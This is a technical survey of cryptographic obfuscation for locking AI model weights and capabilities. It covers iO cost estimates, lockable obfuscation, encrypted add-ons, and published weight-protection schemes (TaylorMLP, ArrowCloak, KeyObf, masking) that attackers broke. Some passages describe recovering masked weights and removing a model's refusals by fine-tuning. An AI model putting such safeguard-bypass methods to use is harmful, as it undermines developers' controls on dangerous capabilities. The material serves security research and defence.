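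In many of these schemes, the user runs the encrypted program and decrypts the final result with a published hint. It is hard to design a hint that reveals nothing else. *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) reports that all current lattice candidates rely on new, non-standard assumptions, and that cryptographers have broken many of them. The paper shows that subexponentially hard LWE would be enough to build indistinguishability obfuscation if combined with a subexponentially secure way to obfuscate pseudorandom functions. This narrows the problem to obfuscating pseudorandom functions, which nobody has yet done from standard assumptions.

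### How slow is it?

Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation* (2026) estimates that the running time of the provable schemes is above λ^10, where λ is typically 100 or 120. With λ = 100, λ^10 is 10^20. Much of the running time comes from nesting one kind of encryption inside another and repeating the process for every bit of the input.

As a rough illustration, suppose obfuscation multiplies the work of running a program by 10^20. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 billion operations to produce one token, because it multiplies and adds once for each weight. The obfuscated model would need about 1.4 × 10^30 operations. A machine that performs 10^18 operations a second, about as fast as a leading scientific supercomputer, would take roughly 44,000 years per token.

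This estimate is probably generous. It counts each multiplication as one operation, but a Boolean circuit needs hundreds of gates or more to multiply two numbers. It also sets λ = 100, but a 1,000-token prompt is about 17,000 bits long, and the security proof holds only if an attack takes more than 2^17,000 steps.

The overhead would have to fall from 10^20 to about 70 million for the same machine to produce one token per second. Most weight holders don't have a supercomputer, and on a graphics card that performs 10^14 operations a second, the overhead could be no more than about 7,000 for the same speed. Buterin hopes that researchers will eventually get obfuscation down to a day on a powerful graphics card, which would be enough for many uses, but not for a chatbot that took a day to produce each word.

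The few implementations have handled only tiny programs. In 2017, one took 23.5 minutes to obfuscate a program that checks whether 32 bits are all 1. The obfuscated program ran in 77 milliseconds but took up 11.6 gigabytes. An obfuscated version of AES, a standard encryption algorithm that an ordinary computer runs in less than a microsecond, would take up an estimated 18 petabytes and need an estimated 272 years for one run.

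### Faster schemes with weaker evidence

**Diamond iO**, from Suegami, Bottazzi and Park's 2025 paper of the same name, is a lattice scheme that replaces the repeated encryption with matrix multiplication, which produces an encoded version of the user's input. The user runs the encrypted program on these encodings, and the final encoding unlocks the output only if the user ran the intended computation. Suegami and colleagues estimate that this makes the replaced step at least 2^118 times faster, so nearly all of the remaining computation comes from the underlying functional encryption. Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, still considers the whole scheme infeasible today, though perhaps only a few optimisations away from some uses. In exchange for the speedup, the scheme's security has a weaker basis. The proof relies on LWE, on a new assumption called all-product LWE, and on private-coin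 evasive LWE, some versions of which have known counterexamples. For general programs, the proof also treats a particular function as an idealised random one. A counterexample to an assumption doesn't necessarily break a scheme that uses it, but it does give less reason to trust the scheme.

*Obfuscation (Part III)* (Buterin, 2026) describes **local mixing**, which uses neither lattices nor elliptic curves. The method first rewrites the program using reversible gates, whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. It then adds many junk gates, shuffles the circuit, and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different groups that do the same thing. Further steps stop users from running the circuit backwards or feeding it unexpected values. There is no proof that breaking the result would mean solving a well-known hard problem, so a developer who used local mixing on a model would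 be back to testing a defence against known attacks. Confidence would have to come from years of failed attacks, as it did for the standard hash functions, and Buterin notes that many earlier obfuscation attempts of this general kind have failed.

### How small could an obfuscated model be?

Size is less of an obstacle than speed. Lu and colleagues cite a method whose obfuscated program is about twice as long as the original, plus a term that depends on the length of the input. For a 14-gigabyte model, the doubling alone would give about 28 gigabytes. The extra term could still be enormous, and even a short program can take a very long time to run.

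Lu and colleagues also proved the first general lower bound. Unless NP problems are easy, every efficient iO scheme must sometimes add a number of gates proportional to *s*/log *s* to a circuit of *s* gates. Their proof uses the problem of finding the smallest circuit that produces a given table of outputs:

1. They show that this problem is NP-hard even to approximate very closely, for circuits with several outputs.
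2. They show that if an obfuscator added fewer gates than the bound, this hardness would rule out a certain basic type of hash function.
3. But if NP problems are hard, cryptographers can use iO to build such hash functions. So the obfuscator can't exist.

For a circuit of a trillion gates, *s*/log *s* is about 25 billion, or 2.5% of the total (the theorem leaves the exact constant open). That would be a trivial overhead for a lock. Today's schemes are far slower than the bound requires, so it leaves room for enormous improvements.

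Lu and colleagues also prove a result that is closer to how people run language models. A model usually consists of a short program and a large file of weights, so a developer might hope to obfuscate only the program and let it read the weights from an ordinary file. No general method can do this if the number of gates in the obfuscated program may depend only on the size of the original program, and not on the size of the file. The proof again assumes that NP problems are hard.

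In *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs*, Jain, Jin and colleagues (2025) study a similar split but allow the program to spend more time reading the public file. They show how to make the length of the obfuscated part depend only on the secret part of the program. That would suit a program with a short secret and a lot of public code, but in the filter argument M and M′ may differ in most of their weights, so nearly the whole model would be secret.

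Their main construction also protects only pairs of programs whose equivalence can be proved in a particular formal system. Such proofs can make obfuscation much more efficient, because the security argument doesn't have to go through all 2^*n* inputs. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), Ma, Dai and Shi used this idea to bring size and running time close to linear in the combined size of the circuit and the proof. But if two trained networks agreed on every permitted prompt, there would be no reason to expect a short proof that they do.

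### Where the assumptions stand in December 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published AI-discovered results about lattices. The effect of these results on iO depends on the difference between structured and unstructured lattices. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that structured lattices have special algebraic properties that make cryptography more efficient. Ring-LWE and Module-LWE are the structured versions of LWE.

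Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these structured problems much faster than anyone had thought possible. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers who saw the results before publication, gives the algorithm's running time as about *n*^O(log *n*) for a fixed number of structured blocks of size *n*. This equals 2^O((log *n*)²), and (log *n*)² is eventually smaller than *n*^ε for every ε > 0. So these problems no longer have the subexponential hardness that iO needs, at least against quantum computers.

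The attack is not practical. CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the current US standards. Ryan adds that those standards use blocks of size 256, 512 or 1,024, and that the attack gains an advantage only at much larger sizes. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) still concludes that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He expects cryptographers to fall back on unstructured LWE, which needs larger keys.

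Anthropic reported no improved attack on unstructured lattices using either ordinary or quantum computers, and CIRG says some of the other results strengthen the theoretical case for their security. CIRG considers the findings meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure, although failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists.

The iO schemes most exposed are those that rely on structured lattices to resist quantum attack. The scheme by Cini and colleagues, for example, uses NTRU, a structured-lattice problem, although whether the new algorithm applies would depend on the exact structure they choose. Schemes based on unstructured LWE avoid this risk but give up one of the main ways of making lattice cryptography faster. The results do not directly affect the pairings in Jain, Lin and Sahai's construction, but that construction was never secure against quantum computers.

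There may be other attacks that aren't public. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on December 2 three US government bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. The agencies did not name the systems and said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Goldwasser (2026), who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that these discoveries are separate from Anthropic's lattice results. Until someone publishes the details, outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries weaken any assumption behind iO, including those about pairings.

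### Does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matter?

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. The hypothesis was that solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* > 0. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, and includes a computer-checked proof.

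A bound of 2^o(*n*) is not enough to contradict the subexponential hardness that iO needs, which is a much weaker requirement than the hypothesis. Subexponential hardness allows attacks whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, as long as it grows at least as fast as some fixed power of *n*, such as √*n*. For example, if a new attack had an exponent of *n*/log *n*, it would take about 2^50,000 steps with *n* equal to one million, whereas an assumption of 2^√*n* hardness requires only that attacks take at least 2^1,000 steps.

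The refutation has had some effect on lattices. CIRG mentions new attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's result, run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time. These attacks also leave subexponential hardness intact. Aggarwal and Jin (2026) note in *Time vs Success Probability Tradeoff for SVP and BDD* that subexponential hardness is all the classic reductions show for LWE, even if the underlying lattice problems are exponentially hard.

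The practical effect is smaller still. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the fastest version of OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every possibility only when the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

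## Which locks can be proved secure?

The 2001 theorem rules out a single obfuscation method for all programs, but cryptographers have found methods that protect particular kinds of program. These kinds include several keyed locks, the simplest of which is a password check.

### Password checks

Cryptographers call a password check a point function, which returns 1 on a single secret input *a* and 0 on everything else. In *Positive Results and Techniques for Obfuscation* (2004), Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai observed that the usual practice of storing only a scrambled password meets the virtual black-box definition if the scrambling function *R* is a random oracle. A random oracle is an idealised public function whose outputs are completely random, and which people can use only by submitting inputs.

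The stored value *R*(*a*) is then a random string unrelated to *a*. An attacker can use it only by guessing an *x*, asking for *R*(*x*) and comparing the result with the stored value. They could have learned the same thing by typing *x* into the password check, so having the code doesn't help them.

Real scrambling functions are not random oracles. A one-way function guarantees only that an attacker can't recover the whole password, and Canetti (1997), in *Towards Realizing Random Oracles*, points out that it might still leak half of the bits. Any function that always turns the same password into the same output also leaks information, for example that two published models have the same password.

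Canetti compares the ideal to a newspaper puzzle. Readers should be able to check their answers against a short printed string, but they should learn no more from it than they could by phoning in guesses to an editor who replies only "right" or "wrong".

Canetti's solution adds randomness. In a simplified version from Weizmann Institute lecture notes, the developer picks a random number *r* and stores *r* and *r*^*a*. To check a guess *x*, the program computes *r*^*x* and compares the result with the stored value. The arithmetic can be done modulo a prime, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. With the toy prime 23, the password 7 and *r* = 2, the stored pair is (2, 13), because 2^7 = 128 leaves a remainder of 13. With *r* = 3, the same password gives (3, 2). A guess of 5 fails against the first pair, because 2^5 = 32 leaves a remainder of 9. Real systems use primes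 hundreds of digits long, and cryptographers believe that recovering a random password from the pair is then infeasible. Canetti's proof needs a strong version of this belief, a variant of the Diffie–Hellman assumption.

Wee (2005), in *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, replaced the random oracle with a permutation that an efficient adversary can reverse on at most polynomially many of its 2^*n* inputs. Wee had no strong intuition about whether such a permutation exists, but proved that this kind of obfuscator needs something like it. The assumption has to be this strong because the definition requires security for every password, including badly chosen ones. A developer who picks the password uniformly at random can rely on a much weaker assumption.

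None of these methods can protect a password that is easy to guess, since an attacker with the code can try every likely candidate. Lynn and colleagues give an example in which five passwords protect a document and an attacker has narrowed each one down to 10,000 possibilities. The attacker needs at most 50,000 guesses if the program checks the passwords one after another, but has 10^20 combinations to search if it reveals only whether all five are right.

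Lynn and colleagues also showed how to protect a network of secrets connected by passwords, in which users discover only the parts their passwords open. A developer could use this to give laboratories different levels of access without revealing to outsiders how the levels are arranged. The proof again assumes a random oracle.

### Programs that almost always refuse

A password check with a random password is an evasive function. A family of programs is evasive if, for every input, a program drawn at random from the family returns 0 except with negligible probability. *Obfuscation for Evasive Functions* (Barak, Bitansky and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a software company that discovers a flaw triggered by a few rare inputs. The company releases a patch that blocks these inputs, but attackers can read the patch to find the inputs and use them on computers that don't have the patch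 yet. An obfuscated patch could block the inputs without revealing them.

Security proofs are simpler for evasive functions because black-box access is almost useless. The University of Toronto's *Lecture 9* explains that a simulator can answer every query with 0 and will almost certainly be right. A cryptographer can therefore prove that an evasive program's code is safe to publish by showing that it looks like code that someone produced without knowing the secret.

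These methods could help with keyed locks, because the locked part of a keyed lock is evasive if the key is random. They could not help with a built-in filter, which is not evasive because anyone can think of a harmless question that it will let through.

But being evasive isn't enough to make a program safe. *Obfuscation for Evasive Functions* constructs a family of evasive circuits for which no method can turn every circuit into a virtual black box. It also shows that the virtual black-box definition protects only facts that fit into one bit. Under certain assumptions, an obfuscated program can hide all such facts and still let an attacker find an input that it accepts. This can't happen if each program accepts only polynomially many inputs, as with a lock that has one key.

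### Lockable obfuscation

In 2017 two teams independently found a way to protect a much larger family of locks, assuming only that the learning with errors (LWE) problem is hard. Wichs and Zirdelis call these locks compute-and-compare programs in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, and Goyal, Koppula and Waters call the technique lockable obfuscation in *Lockable Obfuscation*.

Such a program contains a function *f*, a lock value *y* and a message *z*. Given an input *x*, it computes *f*(*x*) and returns *z* if the result equals *y*. Otherwise, it refuses.

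The function *f* can be any efficient computation. If *f*(*x*) is *x*, the program is a password check that returns a message. Wichs and Zirdelis also describe an *f* that corrects small errors in a biometric scan, so that a second, slightly different scan of the same finger still works.

The obfuscated program reveals nothing about *f*, *y* or *z* except their sizes, as long as *y* is unpredictable to someone who knows *f* and *z*. (Strictly, LWE alone covers any *y* that looks random enough to an efficient adversary. Covering every *y* that is merely infeasible to guess takes a further assumption.)

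The simplest reason for this condition is that an attacker who can guess the password can type it in and receive *z*. Without the condition, the result would also contradict the 2001 theorem. Any yes-or-no program *C* is a compute-and-compare program in which *f* is *C* and *y* is "yes". If the guarantee covered predictable values such as "yes", we could turn every yes-or-no program into a virtual black box. That is impossible, because any program can be rewritten as a yes-or-no program that returns one requested bit of the output at a time.

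The condition also stops a developer from using this method for a content filter. Suppose *f* judges whether a request is harmless, and the program releases an answer if *f* outputs "harmless". An attacker can predict that output, so the guarantee doesn't apply. It can apply only if the user's input leads to an output that an attacker can't predict, and an ordinary question doesn't do that.

### How the construction works

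The construction hides the comparison between *f*(*x*) and *y* in a sum of matrices (grids of numbers):

1. The developer writes *f* as a set of step-by-step programs, one for each bit of its output. Each step reads one bit of the input and moves between five states, and the final state gives the output bit.
2. The developer assigns a random-looking matrix to every state at every step. For each step of each program, they publish two more matrices that link one step to the next, one for an input bit of 0 and one for an input bit of 1.
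3. The user multiplies together the published matrices that match their input. For each output bit, they end up with the matrix assigned to the final state, multiplied by a secret matrix *S*, plus small errors. *S* is the same for every output bit.
4. The developer has chosen the final matrices so that the ones that spell out *y* add up to zero. The user adds up their results. If *f*(*x*) = *y*, the large terms cancel and only the small errors are left.

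For example, suppose we use ordinary numbers instead of matrices and *y* is the two bits 10. The developer assigns 70 to a first bit of 1 and −70 to a second bit of 0. With *S* = 3 and errors of 1 and −2, a user whose input produces 10 gets 211 and −212, which add up to −1. If the developer assigned 25 to a second bit of 1, a user whose input produces 11 gets 211 and 73, which add up to 284, too large to be error alone.

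If *y* is random enough, nobody can tell that one particular combination of the final matrices adds up to zero, so the final matrices all look random. LWE then implies that the published matrices for the last step look random too. The proof works backwards in this way to the first step.

This version handles only fairly simple functions. For other functions, the developer encrypts *f* with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The user computes an encryption of *f*(*x*), and the lock tests whether it decrypts to *y*.

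Goyal and colleagues point out that this proof relies on the hidden value *y* and doesn't go through the possible inputs one at a time. It therefore doesn't need to assume subexponential hardness, as current iO schemes do, although the errors must be very small compared with the other numbers. It uses unstructured LWE, which the lattice results of November 2026 did not break.

With the 2017 schemes, the developer has a negligible chance of producing a lock that also opens for some wrong input. Goyal, Koppula and colleagues (2020) list this as a limitation in *On Perfect Correctness in (Lockable) Obfuscation*.

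The message *z* could in principle be an entire model, but Wichs and Zirdelis use one obfuscated program for each bit of *z*, plus one to test whether the lock should open. A 14-gigabyte model has 112 billion bits, so the developer would need about 112 billion obfuscated programs. The developer would need only 129 if they encrypted the model in the ordinary way and let *z* be the 128-bit encryption key.

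### A keyed lock for any capability

Lockable obfuscation releases a fixed message. With indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), a developer could instead lock a running program M, such as a virology expert, whatever M does and however it works.

The proof uses a pseudorandom generator *G*, which stretches a random λ-bit string into a 2λ-bit string that no efficient adversary can tell from a truly random one. The developer picks a random λ-bit key *k*, computes *t* = *G*(*k*), and writes a program that contains M and *t*. The program takes a question and a proposed key *k*′, returns M's answer if *G*(*k*′) = *t*, and refuses otherwise. The developer obfuscates this program with iO, publishes it, and gives *k* only to vetted laboratories.

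To prove that the published program is useless without the key, imagine changing it in two steps:

1. **Replace *t* with a truly random string of 2λ bits.** Nobody without the key can notice. If someone could, they could also tell *G*'s outputs from random strings, by building the program around a given string, obfuscating it and seeing how the attacker reacts.
2. **Replace the whole program with one that always refuses.** There are only 2^λ possible keys, so *G* has at most 2^λ outputs among the 2^(2λ) strings of that length. A random string is one of them with probability at most 1/2^λ, which for λ = 128 is about 3 in 10^39. So almost certainly no key opens the program, M never runs, and the program refuses every request. It therefore computes the same function as a program that always refuses and doesn't contain M. Once the developer pads this second program to the same size, iO makes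 the two indistinguishable.

An attacker without the key therefore can't tell the published program from an obfuscated program that contains no virology. If they could recover M by reading, editing or fine-tuning the published program, they could use the same method to tell the two programs apart.

*Notes for Lecture 4* (Zhandry and Tran, 2016) uses the same replacement of a pseudorandom string with a random one to build public-key encryption from iO. In the proof for the keyed lock, the second program only has to refuse, so the proof doesn't depend on a second model that may not exist, unlike the argument for putting a filter inside iO.

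### Ordinary encryption does the same more cheaply

The iO lock would be far too slow to use today, but the developer doesn't need it. They can publish a base model that lacks the virology capability, along with an encrypted file of extra weights that supplies it. A vetted laboratory decrypts the file and combines the weights with the base model.

For example, the base model might take up 14 gigabytes and the add-on 200 megabytes. An ordinary computer can decrypt the add-on in about a second. The combined model then runs at normal speed, because nothing in it is obfuscated.

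With standard encryption, no efficient adversary without the key can tell the encrypted add-on from an encrypted file of zeros of the same length. To such an adversary, the package is therefore no more useful than the base model with a worthless file attached. This assumes only that the encryption is secure, which is a much weaker assumption than the existence of iO.

Encryption also protects against an attacker who edits the key check so that it always passes, because there is no check to edit. Decryption uses the key to compute the weights, so a wrong key produces meaningless numbers.

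The key still has to be long and random. Suppose the developer derives it from a password of eight random characters, drawn from an alphabet of 32. Each character contributes 5 bits, so there are 2^40 possible passwords, or about 1.1 trillion. An attacker can test a guess by decrypting a small piece of the file and checking whether the result looks like weights. At a billion guesses a second, they would try every password in about 18 minutes.

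| Key | Guesses per second | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 10^9 | 18 minutes |
| 60 bits | 10^9 | 37 years |
| 60 bits | 10^12 | 13 days |
| 128 bits | 10^12 | about 10^19 years |

A 60-bit password might be safe against one machine, but an attacker can divide the guessing among a thousand. A random 128-bit key avoids this problem, and laboratories can store it in a file so nobody has to remember it.

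The developer can also give each laboratory its own key. They encrypt the add-on once with a main key, then publish a separate encrypted copy of the main key for each laboratory. Each copy adds only a few bytes.

### What happens after someone unlocks it

All of these guarantees hold only against people who don't have the key. Wichs and Zirdelis say that their method offers no meaningful security against users who can predict the lock value.

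A vetted user who unlocks the encrypted add-on has ordinary weights, which they can copy, fine-tune or post online for anyone to use without a key. The iO lock doesn't prevent sharing either, because a user can write the key into the program and share a version that is always unlocked, even if they can't read the weights inside.

If a key leaks, the developer can change it only for the next release. Separate keys for each laboratory don't help, because a laboratory that the developer leaves out of future releases can still open the files it already has.

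A key also doesn't show why someone is asking. A vetted researcher who decides to build a weapon gets the same answers as a colleague working on a vaccine, while a student with a legitimate question but no key gets no answer. The developer could interview people before handing out keys, but nobody reviews a user's questions once that user has decrypted the add-on.

### The capability must be wholly in the encrypted part

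The proof for the encrypted add-on shows that an attacker who has the whole package but not the key has no real advantage over one who has only the base model. An attacker with only the base model could still do harm, because the proof doesn't rule that out.

Suppose a developer trains a model on everything, including virology, and then trains it to refuse virology questions. The developer publishes the refusing version as the base model and encrypts the changes that would undo the refusals. Even if the encryption is unbreakable, the base model still contains the virology knowledge, and anyone with the weights can remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning, without decrypting the changes.

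The lock works as intended only if the capability is entirely in the encrypted part. The same is true of the iO lock if the developer publishes a base model beside it. The developer therefore has to test the base model as if they were publishing it alone, and should include attempts to restore the capability by fine-tuning. If an attacker can get the base model to pass a virology exam after a day of further training, they can do the same with the locked package.

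Even a base model that contains no virology could learn some from outside data, and encrypting the add-on cannot prevent that. To meet the condition, the developer needs a way to train a model so that one capability ends up in a separate set of weights and the rest of the model works well without it.

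## Have locks been built on real model weights, and did they hold?

Researchers have built several locks of this kind, and other researchers have broken many of them. With most of these locks, the owner publishes the weights in an altered form instead of using an encrypted add-on, and the model works properly only for authorised users or with hardware that the owner trusts. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), for example, the key is a small set of the model's most influential weights, without which the model works poorly.

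Most of these schemes are meant to protect a company's property. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers about models that run on users' own devices and found that half of the proposed defences address intellectual property theft.

### OML: a permission for every question

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that anyone can download but that needs the owner's permission for each input. The user sends the owner a short code computed from the input. To approve it, the owner returns a digital signature on that code. The model gives a good answer only if the signature matches the input.

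The paper defines security through two games. In both, the attacker has the complete locked model and can obtain tokens for up to *N* questions.

- **Extraction resistance:** The attacker builds a model that needs no tokens. They win if it gives nearly the same answer as the original to a new, randomly chosen question.
- **Permission forgery resistance:** The attacker receives a new question and wins if they can produce a token that makes the locked model answer it properly.

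A scheme can pass one game and fail the other. For example, if the program only checks the signature before running the ordinary model, nobody can forge a token, but anyone with the code can delete the check.

Cheng and colleagues prove that no scheme is secure against an attacker with unlimited computing time and unlimited tokens, because the attacker can collect answers until they can reproduce the model. They also argue that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would be enough to build OML. Their proof that tokens are hard to forge is a standard reduction, which shows that anyone who forges a token has forged a signature.

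The paper's argument about extraction is only a sketch. It compares two obfuscated programs that compute the same function, one of which has the signature check intertwined with the model. iO makes the two programs hard to tell apart, but both contain the model, and the paper doesn't prove that the model is safe from extraction in either. The proof for the keyed lock avoided this problem because its second program contained no model.

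Another result limits how many tokens the owner can safely issue. An attacker can reach an average squared error of ε after about *d*/ε² authorised answers, where *d* measures how flexible the type of model is, ignoring constants and a small term for the chance of failure. With *d* = 7 billion and ε = 0.1, that is 700 billion answers. Issuing more tokens than this is unsafe, but the theorem doesn't show that issuing fewer is safe. An attacker who wants only the virology answers and starts from another open-weight model would probably need far fewer answers.

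Cheng and colleagues also consider running the model under fully homomorphic encryption, with the owner decrypting each approved answer. They estimate a slowdown of 1,000 to 100,000 times, so an answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours. Ordinary software obfuscation is fast, but they expect a dedicated team to break it eventually.

Their practical version, OML 1.0, is therefore designed to detect unauthorised use rather than prevent it. The owner fine-tunes the model to give particular responses to a set of secret prompts. Companies that host the model sign a licence, put down a deposit and report every use. Inspectors then send the secret prompts to publicly available AI services. If a service gives the trained response but there is no record of the company reporting that use, the company loses its deposit.

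A company that hides a share α of its queries escapes *n* such checks with probability (1 − α)^*n*, so one that hides 10% has about a 0.5% chance of escaping 50 checks. In a model with about 7 billion weights, Cheng and colleagues could embed around 1,000 secret prompts with little loss of accuracy, and at least half typically survived ordinary fine-tuning.

This could work against a business with customers and a deposit to lose. But someone who runs the model at home has no public service for inspectors to query, and can use the model without a token.

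### TaylorMLP: weights recovered for 22 cents

TaylorMLP, published in 2024, locks a language model without a key. It replaces the weights in some layers with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of simple terms that approximates what the layer computes. The released model gives nearly the same answers, but up to eight times more slowly, so a company could give away the slow version and keep the fast one for paying customers. The paper also claimed that fine-tuning the released version was infeasible.

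They gave no formal definition of security. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, by Yang, Tang and colleagues, supplies three, each of which gives the attacker the released weights:

- **Weight recovery:** The attacker tries to reconstruct the original weights, to within a small error.
- **Efficient inference:** The attacker tries to produce the released model's answer to a given input with less computation than the released model needs.
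- **Indistinguishability:** The attacker also sees two different sets of original weights, trained on the same data, and has to guess which one the developer released in altered form.

An attacker who can recover the weights can usually win the other two games as well, by running the recovered weights or comparing them with the two candidates. (For efficient inference, this assumes that recovery costs less than the computation it saves. With TaylorMLP, recovery takes minutes, so it pays off only over many inputs.)

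Preventing weight recovery is a weak goal, since an attacker may be able to misuse a model without knowing its exact weights. But indistinguishability seems too strong a requirement. The released model has to work like the original, so the attacker can run it and both candidates on the same input and see which answers match. Two separately trained models would almost always give different answers on some input.

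TaylorMLP failed even the weakest test. Yang and colleagues found that the original weights can be calculated from the published coefficients. In six models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, they recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights to within 1%. The largest model took under ten minutes on an ordinary computer without a graphics card, at an estimated cost of $0.22.

### Masking weights on users' devices

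A company that installs its fine-tuned model on customers' phones may want to hide the weights from the phones' owners. One approach relies on trusted hardware, a secure part of the processor that the owner can't inspect. This part is too slow to run a whole language model, so it sends the large matrix multiplications to the ordinary graphics chip, which the owner can inspect. To protect a weight matrix *W*, the secure part gives the graphics chip only a masked version. The chip multiplies the input *X* by this masked matrix, and the secure part corrects the result to *XW*.

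The correction has to take much less computation than the multiplication. The secure part could hide *W* well by adding a full matrix of random numbers *R*, but it would then have to compute *XR*, which takes as long as computing *XW*. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a single row of input, computing *XR* takes a million multiplications, while undoing a mask that only rescales the columns takes 1,000 divisions.

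Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that seven published schemes use only four kinds of mask, all of which take little compute. The masks change a small share of the entries, add a matrix built from a few repeated patterns, shuffle the columns, or rescale the columns. They also proved that every efficient combination of these masks is a special case of one general formula.

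In the paper's security game, the attacker knows the public model the company started from, can record several masked versions of the weights, and has a set of labelled examples at most 1% the size of the original training set. The attacker wins by building a model whose accuracy is within five percentage points of that of the company's model.

Zhou and colleagues attacked five of the published schemes, as well as all four masks combined, and every one failed.

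| What the attacker had | Average accuracy of the attacker's model |
|---|---|
| The unmasked weights | 91.1% |
| Weights masked by one of the five published schemes | 90.3% to 90.6% |
| Weights masked in all four ways | 90.0% |
| Only the public model and the examples | 62.5% |

The masks fail because they leave the direction of each column mostly visible. For example, doubling the column (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which points the same way. Fine-tuning usually changes the directions only slightly, so the attacker can match the masked columns to those of the public model.

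Changing the masks more often can weaken the protection, because each change gives the attacker another version to compare. Zhou and colleagues propose new masks that mix columns and rows together, which lowered the attacker's average accuracy to 62.2%. But they tested these masks only against their existing attack, which they didn't adapt to the new design, and they don't claim that the masks are secure in general.

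### A reduction in the wrong direction

ArrowCloak, one of the five schemes, came with both test results and an argument that recovering the weights meant solving learning with errors (LWE). In that argument, the public model's weights are the masked weights multiplied by a secret matrix, plus an error equal to the small changes made by fine-tuning. This looks like LWE, the problem of finding a secret from many equations with small errors.

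*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the resemblance to LWE doesn't prove ArrowCloak secure. A security proof has to show that anyone who could unmask the weights could also solve LWE. ArrowCloak's designers showed only that the unmasking problem can be written in the notation of LWE, which is also true of many easy problems. An ordinary system of linear equations, for example, is LWE with every error equal to zero, and computers solve such systems quickly.

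LWE also requires random coefficients and independent errors, but in ArrowCloak both depend on the same fine-tuned weights. The designers also rounded the weights to whole numbers incorrectly, leaving the two sides of the equation on different scales.

A faulty proof doesn't mean that a scheme is easy to break, but Liu and colleagues also found an attack. ArrowCloak adds multiples of the same secret column to all the others, which leaves a pattern across the whole matrix. The researchers used only the masked weights and the public model to rebuild three classifiers, and the copies agreed with the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. In a separate test with 512 secret columns, agreement fell to 48%, but the attack still recovered 99.98% of the hidden column order, and the secure part of the processor had to do more computation.

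The proof for lockable obfuscation goes in the right direction, but the construction needs large random matrices and slow computation, which the masking schemes are designed to avoid. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes another failure with a similar cause, in which a system reuses a fixed set of random masks to save time and so leaks all of the model's weights.

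### KeyObf: half the weights still visible

*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning as a Service* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes KeyObf, which combines masking with a key and doesn't need trusted hardware. KeyObf multiplies the weights in some layers by secret numbers and corrects for this later in the network. The published model contains only part of each correction, and the rest is in an encrypted file that authorised users can open. KeyObf also renames the network's operations, adds fake connections and hides the weights inside compiled code.

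The researchers tested it on six small image classifiers. With the right key, average accuracy was 71.38%, compared with 71.39% for the originals. Average running time rose from about 209 to 391 milliseconds, and only about one millisecond of the increase came from the key.

If an attacker bypasses the check on the encrypted file, the model still gives useless answers, because the missing numbers are part of the calculation. This improves on a check that an attacker can delete. However, a standard analysis tool extracted 48.9% of the weights while the model was running, and it extracted the same share when the researchers removed the key mechanism.

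The missing numbers also tolerate small errors, unlike a cryptographic key, which is useless if one bit is wrong. In one configuration, KeyObf kept at least 90% of its original accuracy when all the numbers were about 3% too high. An attacker can therefore make a guess, see whether the model improves, and adjust. A search with 2,000 tries restored at least 90% of the original accuracy in all three trials when the model needed ten numbers, but no trial succeeded when it needed 88 or more. That search used only the model's measured error on 100 labelled images, though. Someone who has the weights could instead treat the missing numbers as extra weights and train them.

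Every user's encrypted file also contains the same numbers. If one user publishes them, the model is unlocked for everyone.

### Proofs and failed attacks

| Scheme | Reason to trust it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| OML built with iO | A reduction for forgery, a sketch for extraction | Far too slow to run |
| TaylorMLP | An informal argument | Broken |
| ArrowCloak | A claimed link to LWE, in the wrong direction | Broken by two separate attacks |
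| The other four masking schemes | Mostly tests against known attacks | Broken by one common attack |
| Zhou and colleagues' new masks | Tests against one attack | No adapted attack yet |
| KeyObf | Standard cryptography for the key file, tests for the weights | About half the weights extracted |

None of the attacks broke a standard cipher or solved LWE. In KeyObf, for example, an attacker can ignore the encrypted file and target the masked weights, which have no security proof. The masking schemes had withstood their designers' own tests, but later attackers used different methods. ArrowCloak appeared at a major security conference in 2025, and Liu and colleagues published their attack the following August.

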